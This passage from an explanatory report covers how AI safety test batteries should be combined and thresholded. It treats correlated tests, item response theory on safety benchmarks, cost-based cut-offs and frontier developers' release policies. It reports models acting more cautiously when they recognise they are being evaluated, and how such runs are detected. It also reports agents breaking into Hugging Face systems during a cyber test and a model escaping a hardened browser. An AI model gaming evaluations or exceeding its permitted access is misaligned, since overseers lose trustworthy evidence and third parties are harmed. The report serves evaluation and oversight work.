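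With three tests and ρ = 0.3, an unacceptable system whose flaw is hidden about as well as average (θ = 0) passes each test 27 percent of the time and all three about 2 percent of the time. A system whose flaw is two standard deviations better hidden passes each test 75 percent of the time and all three 43 percent of the time. Averaged over all unacceptable systems, the chance of passing all three is 6.6 percent, more than twice the 2.7 percent for independent tests. Retention under pass-all rises only slightly, from 85.7 to 87.0 percent. In a pool where half the systems are acceptable, clearance precision falls from 97 to 93 percent.

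### Why stricter rules raise precision

Within this model, Pollanen proves that each extra required pass raises precision. The proof compares how often acceptable and unacceptable systems get exactly j passes. The ratio of acceptable to unacceptable systems rises with j, because systems that pass a large share of tests are more likely to be acceptable. Among the systems cleared by a rule requiring r passes, those with exactly r therefore have the lowest ratio. Raising the requirement to r + 1 removes them and leaves a higher proportion of acceptable systems.

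A similar argument shows that adding a test to a pass-all battery raises precision. As more tests are added, precision approaches 100 percent, but retention falls toward zero. A screener who cared only about precision would always choose pass-all and keep adding tests, and could end up with a battery that clears almost no systems.

Pollanen proposes setting a precision target and then choosing the most lenient r-of-k rule that meets it. Requiring more passes never retains more acceptable systems, so this rule keeps at least as many of them as any other r-of-k rule that meets the target. If no rule meets the target, Pollanen concludes that the battery is inadequate and does not default to pass-all.

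The proof assumes that each test does better than chance and that the correlation between tests is the same for acceptable and unacceptable systems. If the correlation differs, a stricter rule can lower precision. Suppose two tests miss exactly the same unacceptable systems, but their false alarms on acceptable ones are independent. Requiring a system to pass both leaves false clearance at 30 percent and cuts retention from 95 to 90.25 percent. In a pool with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable systems, precision then drops from 76 to 75 percent. R. J. Marshall studied this question for medical tests in *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989). According to Fanshawe and colleagues' summary, requiring two clean results usually makes a clean verdict more trustworthy, but it may not if the tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs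 between sick and healthy people.

### What correlation costs

Pollanen then calculates how correlation affects a demanding release decision, assuming p = 0.3, η = 0.05, 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, and a target of 99 percent precision. To meet that target, a rule must clear unacceptable candidates at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it clears acceptable ones.

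| Correlation ρ | Tests needed under pass-all | Retention | Most lenient rule with 80 tests | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% | 41 of 80 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% | 64 of 80 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% | 80 of 80 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% | none | – |

These figures are calculated from the model's assumptions, not measured on any real battery of tests. Nobody has shown that safety tests have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 in Pollanen's sense, and no criterion has 5,182 equally good tests.

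The table shows that the case for lenient rules weakens when tests are correlated. With 80 independent tests, a screener can allow 39 failures and still meet the target. At a correlation of 0.3, the screener cannot allow any failures, and the battery blocks 72 percent of acceptable candidates. The precision of the 15-of-20 rule falls from 99.6 percent under independence to 18 percent at that correlation.

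Multiplying error rates as if tests were independent is most inaccurate for large batteries. For 20 tests under pass-all, assuming independence gives a false-clearance rate of 3.5 in 100 billion. At a correlation of 0.3, the rate is about 1 in 1,000, roughly 27 million times higher. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) finds that ignoring dependence usually introduces only a small bias into estimates from imperfect medical tests, but it does not address the chance that a flawed system passes all 20 tests.

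Pollanen points out that 20 correlated tests cannot generally be equated with a single number of independent ones, such as five, because correlation changes false clearance and retention by different amounts. Dependence also does not always destroy information. Two tests could each pass half of the acceptable systems and half of the unacceptable ones, so that neither is useful alone. If their results always agree for acceptable systems and always disagree for unacceptable ones, the pair identifies every system correctly. Real tests are unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows that Pollanen's results hold for one particular kind of dependence.

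### A release decision with the wrong correlation

In Pollanen's example, a team has 500 checkpoints, 10 of them acceptable, and a battery of 12 tests with the usual error rates. The team has not measured the correlation and assumes it is 0.2.

| Correlation | Rule | Retention | Precision | Expected false clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 of 12 | 62% | 94% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 11 of 12 | 86% | 79% | 2.3 |
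| 0.4 | 12 of 12 | 69% | 62% | 4.3 |
| 0.4 | 11 of 12 | 86% | 40% | 12.8 |

If the team is right about the correlation, no rule reaches 99 percent precision. Pass-all comes closest at 94 percent, and the team would have to decide openly whether that is good enough. If the correlation is really 0.4, pass-all clears about 11 checkpoints on average, four of them unacceptable. The team would see nothing wrong, since every cleared checkpoint has passed all 12 tests.

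Misjudging the correlation lowers precision by 32 percentage points, while relaxing the rule from 12 passes to 11 at the assumed correlation lowers it by 15. A team debating whether to forgive one failure may therefore be focusing on the smaller problem. Adding more tests is an unreliable fix, because a pass-all battery would need 22 tests to reach 99 percent precision at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

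### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a team whose senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied how much real safety benchmarks overlap. They collected answers from up to 192 language models to 5,255 questions and analysed them with item response theory, a method from educational testing.

The theory treats each question as an item with its own properties. In the version they used, the probability that an AI model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

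P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(s − b))),

where s is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 95 percent for an item with a discrimination of 3. "Ability" here can mean a tendency to refuse, so a difficult item is a harmful request that even fairly cautious models answer.

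Item response theory estimates model abilities and item properties together, so it can distinguish models that have similar raw scores. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* to a benchmark on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95 percent. The estimated abilities of those 67 models still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. When scores are this close to perfect, though, such differences depend on the few questions that any of the models got wrong.

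Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of eight benchmarks. Using the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for a smaller set of factors behind the eight abilities. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They labelled the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Not all of their statistical criteria supported three factors, and they treat only the existence of at least two as robust. Whether there are two factors or three, the eight benchmarks provide far fewer than eight separate kinds of evidence.

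Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two popular tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so a model's result on one largely predicts its result on the other. Giving each test a full vote in a majority rule, or full weight in an average, counts much the same behaviour twice.

### What a negative correlation does to pass-all

Scores on both of these tests correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

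Under pass-all, few systems pass when the tests are negatively correlated. Suppose abilities follow a normal distribution and a screener sets the pass mark on each of two tests at the median, so that half of all systems pass each one. About 42 percent of systems would pass both tests if the correlation were 0.89, and 25 percent would if it were zero. Only 11 to 13 percent would pass both if the correlation were between −0.77 and −0.67.

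Refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones are separate requirements, and most of the models in the study were better at one than the other, so a screener should not conclude that one of the tests is faulty. Under a pass-all rule, OR-Bench-Hard screens out models that refuse too many harmless requests, as China's limit on refusing legitimate questions does. If the screener instead averages many refusal tests with one over-refusal test, a model can raise its score by refusing more of everything.

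For tests of a single criterion, negative dependence between errors would help. With two tests, p = 0.3 and η = 0.05, it could cut the false-clearance rate under pass-all from 9 percent to zero, if no flawed system passed both. Retention would fall from 90.25 percent to 90 percent at worst. This trade-off is favorable only because false alarms are rare. Fanshawe and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two tests always disagree. A pass-all rule would then clear no system, acceptable or not.

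### Correlation across all models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench across all their models, good and bad together. Pollanen's ρ is the correlation among systems of the same true status, so it would be a mistake to look up 0.89 in Pollanen's calculations.

Pooling acceptable and unacceptable systems can make the results of two tests correlate even when the tests are independent within each class. In a pool with equal numbers of each, with p = 0.3 and η = 0.05, acceptable systems pass both tests about 90 percent of the time and unacceptable ones 9 percent of the time. Across the whole pool, the pass/fail results have a correlation of 0.45, although ρ is zero and multiplying the two tests' pass rates gives the exact joint pass rate within each class. Two good tests of the same criterion should produce this kind of correlation.

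The two figures also differ in what they correlate: the 0.89 is for abilities that the researchers estimated from hundreds of questions, while ρ is for hidden scores on single pass/fail tests. The pass/fail results themselves have a different correlation from ρ. In Pollanen's model, if systems pass each test half the time, a ρ of 0.5 gives results with a correlation of one third.

To estimate ρ, a screener would have to sort systems into acceptable and unacceptable by some independent means and measure the correlation within each group. Pollanen suggests sorting them by a separate, held-out criterion. The estimates would then hold for true acceptability only if the screener had evidence that this criterion tracks it. Until someone does this for safety benchmarks, the 0.89 is a good reason to suspect that the two tests miss some of the same flaws, but it is not enough to work out how many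 flawed models pass both.

### Checking an individual model's results

Item response theory can also help show whether a model's answers are typical of it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated test recognition by telling models, in a system prompt, that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every HarmBench item, others only for one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared.

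The person-fit check flags improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items and passing hard ones. With a threshold that would flag 10 percent of ordinary models, it caught 90 percent of runs with extra caution in one category and 97 percent of runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35 percent of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. This gap matters because caution throughout is what would let a model pass a whole battery of refusal tests.

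When a model is cautious throughout a test, comparing it with its own earlier results works better. Such caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of refusing from 50 to 84 percent on an item with a discrimination of 1. Comparing results from a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model flagged 84 percent of these runs. However, a new model has no earlier estimate, and a model that was already cautious during the earlier test would show no change. The experiments also relied on prompts to change the models' behavior, and a model trained to behave differently under test might be harder to detect.

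A screener can use the same data to check whether a service still behaves like the model they tested. A 40-item test on at least one benchmark separated 99.5 percent of the 8,911 pairs of models. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities but gave different results on a median of 1,052 items, so the researchers used a "fingerprint" of individual responses. They collected fresh answers to 500 items from 16 services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under different names.

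Fingerprints need careful calibration, because a service does not reproduce its own answers exactly and some judges magnify small changes. On repeated runs, the median service's results changed on 2.8 percent of items scored by one benchmark's classifier and 25 percent of items scored by TruthfulQA's judge, which measures how similar an answer is to reference answers. One service's results changed on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items over two months, more than the researchers could attribute to ordinary variation. They concluded that its behaviour had changed, but the method cannot show whether the provider had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

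Duplicate entries also affect estimates of dependence. A sample that contains one model under two names, or ten checkpoints from a single training run, holds less independent evidence than a sample of the same size made up of unrelated models.

### The data needed for a guarantee

A screener can avoid estimating ρ by testing the whole rule directly on systems of known status. Pollanen describes a procedure:

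1. Fix the battery, the pass marks and a shortlist of rules in advance.
2. Collect acceptable and unacceptable systems that are independent of one another and representative of those the screen will face.
3. For each rule, use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method to calculate an upper bound on false clearance and a lower bound on retention.
4. Combine the two bounds with the base rate into a lower bound on precision, and choose the most lenient rule whose bound meets the target.

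The guarantee remains valid after the search for the best rule because the bounds are wide enough to hold for every shortlisted rule at once. With 20 rules and 95 percent overall confidence, each of the 40 bounds can have at most a 0.00125 probability of failing.

This takes a lot of data when acceptable systems are rare. Suppose the screener wants 99 percent precision, there are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, and retention is known to be at least 30 percent. The upper bound on false clearance can then be at most about 0.003 percent. If the screener tests N unacceptable systems and the rule clears none of them, the bound is 1 − 0.00125^(1/N), which is low enough only when N reaches about 221,000. If retention could be as low as 9.7 percent, N would have to be about 682,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues believe theirs is the largest study of its kind, and it had 192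 models in total, ranging in quality.

The number of unacceptable systems needed depends heavily on the precision target and the share of acceptable systems in the pool. For 90 percent precision in a pool where half the systems are acceptable, the same formula gives about 200. A developer might be able to build that many deliberately flawed models, but the guarantee would apply to real candidates only if the artificial flaws were as hard to detect as natural ones.

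Pollanen adds that the guarantee no longer holds if a screener keeps collecting data and rechecking the bound until the result is favourable. The bound applies to cleared systems in general, so it also does not cover a system that a team releases because it scored highest among several cleared checkpoints.

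## How strict a screen should be

Pollanen's examples use a precision target of 99 percent, but the right target depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A screener who thinks a false clearance would be disastrous has reason to block a system on weaker evidence than one who thinks it would be a nuisance.

### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that a system is unacceptable, given its test results. Let C_clearance be the cost of clearing an unacceptable system and C_rejection the cost of blocking an acceptable one, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Clearing the system has an expected cost of q × C_clearance, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_rejection. Clearing is therefore the cheaper choice if

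q × C_clearance < (1 − q) × C_rejection,

which rearranges to

q < C_rejection / (C_rejection + C_clearance).

If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the screener should clear a system only if the probability that it is unacceptable is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent.

With a miss rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, each pass on an independent test multiplies those odds by about 3.2. The table shows how many passes in a row a system needs.

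| Cost ratio | Cut-off for q | Passes needed if 50% of the pool is unacceptable | Passes needed if 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 4 | 3 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 6 | 5 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 0.01% | 8 | 7 |

The cost ratio also determines how many failed tests a screener can accept. With six independent tests and a ratio of 99 to 1, a system with five passes and one failure has a q of about 4 percent in the first pool and 0.5 percent in the second. The screener should therefore require six passes in the first pool but only five in the second.

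The cut-off can be stricter than a precision target because it applies to each system separately, while a precision target is an average over all the cleared systems. Suppose a tenth of systems are unacceptable and the screener uses a 2-of-3 rule. About 98 percent of the cleared systems are acceptable, but a system that passes exactly two evaluations has a 13 percent chance of being unacceptable. Even a screener with a cut-off of 10 percent should block that system.

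### When people disagree about the costs

Suppose a developer thinks a false clearance is 9 times as bad as a false rejection, and a regulator thinks it is 999 times as bad. Both would clear a system with a q below 0.1 percent and block one with a q above 10 percent. Between those values, the developer would clear the system and the regulator would block it.

A system from the evenly split pool that has passed four independent tests has a q of just under 1 percent, so the developer would clear it and the regulator would not. If it passed two more, both would clear it. If it failed the fifth, q would rise to about 12 percent and both would block it. If good independent tests are available, running more of them may be easier than agreeing on how bad each kind of error is.

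A single screener can also be unsure how much worse a false clearance is than a false rejection. Suppose they know the loss from a false rejection but think the loss from a false clearance is equally likely to be 9 or 999 times as large. The rule compares expected losses, so they should average the two possible losses, which gives a ratio of 504 to 1 and a cut-off of 0.2 percent. Averaging the two cut-offs instead would give about 5 percent, which is far too lenient.

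### The argument for precaution

People who favour precaution argue that the cut-off for the most dangerous systems should be very low, because wrongly clearing one would do severe harm that is hard to reverse, while delaying one would do little harm.

How strict a screen should be depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely an unacceptable system is to cause it if cleared. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose the harm would cost $200 billion, and blocking an acceptable system would cost $100 million. If a cleared unacceptable system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the harm, the cut-off is about 0.5 percent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the cut-off is 33 percent. Nobody has good data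 on how likely such a system is to cause the harm.

Whether the harm is reversible depends partly on how the developer releases the system. Nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once other people have downloaded them, but a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The same test results could therefore justify allowing a company to offer a model on its servers but blocking the release of its weights. Withdrawing the model would still not undo an attack already carried out with it.

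Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a developer holds back a model that is good at finding security flaws, criminals may exploit a flaw that the model would have helped a defender fix. Blocking a release also doesn't prevent harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The claim that delay does little harm is the weakest of the three. After that incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and tightened security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company has an interest in stressing the burden of safety measures, and it gives no total. Delay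 also harms people who would have used the model, and they have no say in the decision.

Extra safeguards also have drawbacks after release. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. This is the same over-refusal problem, but it occurs in the system around the model.

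A delay is easiest to justify when the screener uses it to run a test that could change the verdict. Without new tests or better safeguards, a delay only postpones the harm and the benefit.

Even if all three claims are true, they do not support a cut-off of zero. No finite set of tests can reduce q to zero, so a screener who demanded proof of safety would block every system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accordingly commits the company to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), asks for safeguards proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

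### From test results to a threshold decision

None of these three developers publishes a cost ratio. They set capability thresholds instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which also set such thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold usually needs stronger safeguards, so crossing one does not by itself block a release.

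OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

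The 2025 framework sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold:

1. Every covered model takes a suite of automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous.
2. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group decides that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decides that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive", such as probing by experts or a laboratory study.
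4. The group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

OpenAI gives no formula for the third step. If only some scores cross their indicative thresholds, the group uses its judgement, based partly on how much it trusts each test.

Cheap early tests save money, but they have to be good at catching dangerous models. Suppose the group cleared every model that passed the automated tests and sent the rest to a deep dive, which could also clear them. A dangerous model would then have two chances to get through, as it does under a pass-any rule. If the automated stage missed 2 percent of dangerous models, the deep dive missed 10 percent, and the two erred independently, 11.8 percent of dangerous models would get through. If the automated stage missed 30 percent, 37 percent would get through. The group can avoid this by ordering a deep dive even when the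 automated scores are low.

Google DeepMind builds in a safety margin by setting an "alert threshold", meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. For example, if scores could rise by 15 points between assessments and a score of 80 indicated danger, the alert would have to be set at 65 or lower. The margin also leads to extra reviews of models that score between 65 and 80 but are not dangerous.

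When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed. If the company judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. Moving the threshold is reasonable if it was set too low, but it could also be used to explain away a warning. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

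Safety margins are hard to measure. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy updates that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which again left Anthropic to judge the distance.

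Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, relies more openly on argument. The company's experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. According to Anthropic's system card (September 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2.

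OpenAI has since proposed a more general measure for limits that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base these limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. A single number would be easier to apply than a committee's judgement, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the limit.

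### Tests that rule a capability out

Some tests are useful mainly when a model does badly on them. If an attack requires a certain skill, a model without that skill cannot carry it out, but a model with it may still lack other skills the attack requires. Evaluators call these tests rule-out evaluations.

Suppose only 1 percent of dangerous models score low on a test, but 60 percent of harmless ones score high. A low score multiplies the odds that a model is harmless by 40 (0.4/0.01), while a high score multiplies them by about 0.6 (0.6/0.99). If the odds start at 9 to 1, a low score raises them to 360 to 1, which is enough to clear the model if clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as failing to clear a harmless one. A high score lowers them to about 5 to 1, so the model needs harder tests, but the score does not show that it is dangerous.

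Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. Once nearly every harmless model also scores high, the test can clear almost none of them. The test also fails if evaluators don't elicit the model's best performance. If weak elicitation led 20 percent of dangerous models to score low, a low score in the example would only double the odds that the model is harmless. OpenAI tries to prevent this by testing versions of its models that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, but it still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

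Even with good tests, ruling out a capability can become impractical. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on that judgement alone. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because crossing the threshold would have required something similar.

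### Classifying a model as dangerous before the evidence is in

A developer who cannot rule a capability out can release the model with extra safeguards, which is often better than either clearing or blocking it. Suppose a false rejection costs 1 unit and a false clearance 99. Safeguards cost 0.1 units and prevent 90 percent of the harm. The expected costs are then:

- 99q for an ordinary release
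- 0.1 + 9.9q for a release with safeguards
- 1 − q for blocking the model

When the probability q that a model is dangerous is 1 percent, an ordinary release and a block both have an expected loss of 0.99, while a release with safeguards has an expected loss of about 0.2. Safeguards have the lowest expected loss for any q between about 0.11 and 8.3 percent. Treating a model as dangerous can therefore make sense even when it probably is not.

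OpenAI has several times taken precautions before establishing that a model had reached a risk threshold. In June 2025, it began strengthening safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, after a few days of preliminary tests on Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It monitored Astra more closely and paused internal work that did not yet meet its new security controls. Other work on Astra continued, although the 2025 framework's guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

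On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

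The expert assessments are the strongest evidence because they come closest to the definition of Critical. However, the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successes against only a few. The classification therefore required some judgement, and the cost rule favours erring towards Critical if the safeguards are affordable.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards as a whole were sufficient for release, but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Its announcement does not give a minimum acceptable refusal rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised the 2025 framework for not specifying how much assurance safeguards must provide. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to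 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

Changing the cut-offs can easily change a decision based on both capability and safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tested four models on chemistry knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests. They set cut-offs of 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent compliance, which they describe as arbitrary. Only GPT-4o exceeded both. OpenAI's o1 had similar knowledge but complied less than 15 percent of the time, so they considered it apparently safe to offer through a controlled service if OpenAI kept the weights secure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55 percent on knowledge and also complied less than 15 percent of the time, which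 suggested that even broader access might be safe. With an accuracy cut-off of 50 percent, Claude would have been in the same category as o1.

### Which result would change the verdict?

Developers often publish test scores without explaining how they used them to reach a verdict. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. For example, OpenAI reported that its o3 model was close to the High threshold for biology but had not crossed it. But o3 scored near the top of the scale on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of High, or what results would have met the threshold.

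Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at the other two companies. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of Claude Sonnet 4's biology tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests mattered to its verdict. He accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company had not stated its thresholds for those tests either.

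He also argued that weak elicitation made the scores too low. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods and raised performance on one set from 5 to 100 percent. The model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

Anthropic does not answer Stein-Perlman directly in its 2026 policy, but it argues that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in detail yet which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a fair reason not to fix the decisive results in advance for future models, since a test chosen today may be too easy in a year. It is a weaker defence once the tests are over, because a developer can then say which results it relied on and how much worse they would have had to be to change the verdict. OpenAI already chooses its indicative thresholds before testing, so it could publish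 them with the scores.

Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a low score is strong evidence of safety or almost none. They also cannot tell whether the developer moved the threshold after seeing the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found that developers' reporting was still limited in some areas.

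### Errors that nobody observes

A false clearance can come to light when the system harms someone, but developers rarely deploy a blocked system, so they usually cannot discover that a rejection was wrong. Lenders similarly never learn which of the loan applicants they turned down would have repaid.

Even a screener who eventually learned the true status of every cleared system could calculate only precision, not retention. In the earlier pool of 100 systems, half of them unacceptable, a single test clears 47.5 acceptable and 15 unacceptable systems on average and blocks the other 37.5. Precision is therefore 76 percent. Retention is actually 95 percent, but from the cleared systems alone the screener could tell only that it lies between 56 percent, if all the blocked systems were acceptable, and 100 percent, if they were all unacceptable.

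This can make a screen stricter than the harms from both kinds of error justify. If the screener responded to the 15 false clearances by requiring passes on three independent tests, their average number would fall to 1.4. False rejections would rise from 2.5 to 7.1, but the screener would see only the drop in false clearances. A developer may have the opposite bias, because it sees the sales it loses by blocking a model, while the harm from a false clearance may be rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the model.

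Precautionary classification makes the problem harder. If a developer puts strong safeguards on a model and no disaster follows, either the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Astra is an exception because OpenAI kept testing it after the first warning and reached a firmer conclusion.

Screeners can collect some of the missing evidence without a full release by running more thorough tests on a random sample of blocked systems or giving a few trusted testers access. They can also run a safeguard in observation-only mode, where it records what it would have stopped without stopping it. OpenAI did this in a simulated environment when testing whether Astra would cheat. After release, when OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action, which could reveal some false alarms. In other settings, such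 as software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

A lender can estimate how often it wrongly rejects people by approving a few applicants it would normally reject and seeing who repays. A screener could do the same with a low-risk chatbot, but not with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. As the suspected capability gets more dangerous, screeners can learn less from releasing blocked systems and have to rely more on further tests to estimate false rejections. Those tests may share the errors of the first ones.

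## Test items that favour some model families

Using the same cut-off for every developer is fair only if the tests work equally well on all developers' models. Models in the same family share a developer or a base model, and therefore much of their training. If some questions are easier for one family for reasons unrelated to the criterion, more of its unacceptable models will pass, and acceptable models from other families will fail more often than they should.

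A gap between two families' average scores does not show that a test is biased. One developer may have worked harder on making its models refuse dangerous requests, in which case they should score higher. Educational testers face the same problem, so they look for biased questions by comparing students from different groups who have equal ability.

### Bias at equal ability

An item shows **differential item functioning (DIF)** if test-takers from two groups have different chances of passing it despite having the same level of the trait the test targets. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish uniform DIF, where the item favours the same group at every level of ability, from non-uniform DIF, where the favoured group depends on the level.

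**Measurement invariance** is the absence of such differences. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a definition from 1993 by the psychologist William Meredith. A result R is invariant if, for every level t of the trait ξ (the Greek letter xi) and every group g,

F(R | ξ = t, g) = F(R | ξ = t),

where F is the probability distribution of the result. In other words, once we know how strongly a model tends to refuse harmful requests, learning who built it should not change our prediction of its answers.

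A simple model shows how invariance can fail. Suppose the score on an item is

R = α + λξ + ε,

where ε is random noise. If α is higher for one family, its models get a higher score on the item at every level of the trait, which is uniform DIF. If λ differs between families, the item tracks the trait more closely in one of them, and the size of the advantage depends on the level. Researchers sometimes settle for a weaker property, metric invariance, which requires only λ to be equal. That still leaves the families' average scores incomparable, because one family may have a higher α.

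### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The most widely known check for uniform differential item functioning (DIF) comes from medical statistics, where Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel introduced it in 1959. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the groups' results on the item within each band, and then combines the comparisons.

Suppose families X and Y have 40 models each. Most of X's models are in the higher of two ability bands, and most of Y's are in the lower one. The table shows how many models pass each of two items.

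| Ability band | Item 1, X | Item 1, Y | Item 2, X | Item 2, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 12 of 30 |
| Higher | 24 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Both | 28 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Item 1 favours neither family. Models from X and Y pass it at the same rate within each ability band, 40 percent in the low band and 80 percent in the high band. X's overall pass rate is 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for Y, only because X has more high-ability models. Item 2 favours Y, whose models do better in each band, even though both families pass it half the time overall.

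The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio expresses this in one number:

odds ratio = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N), summed over the bands.

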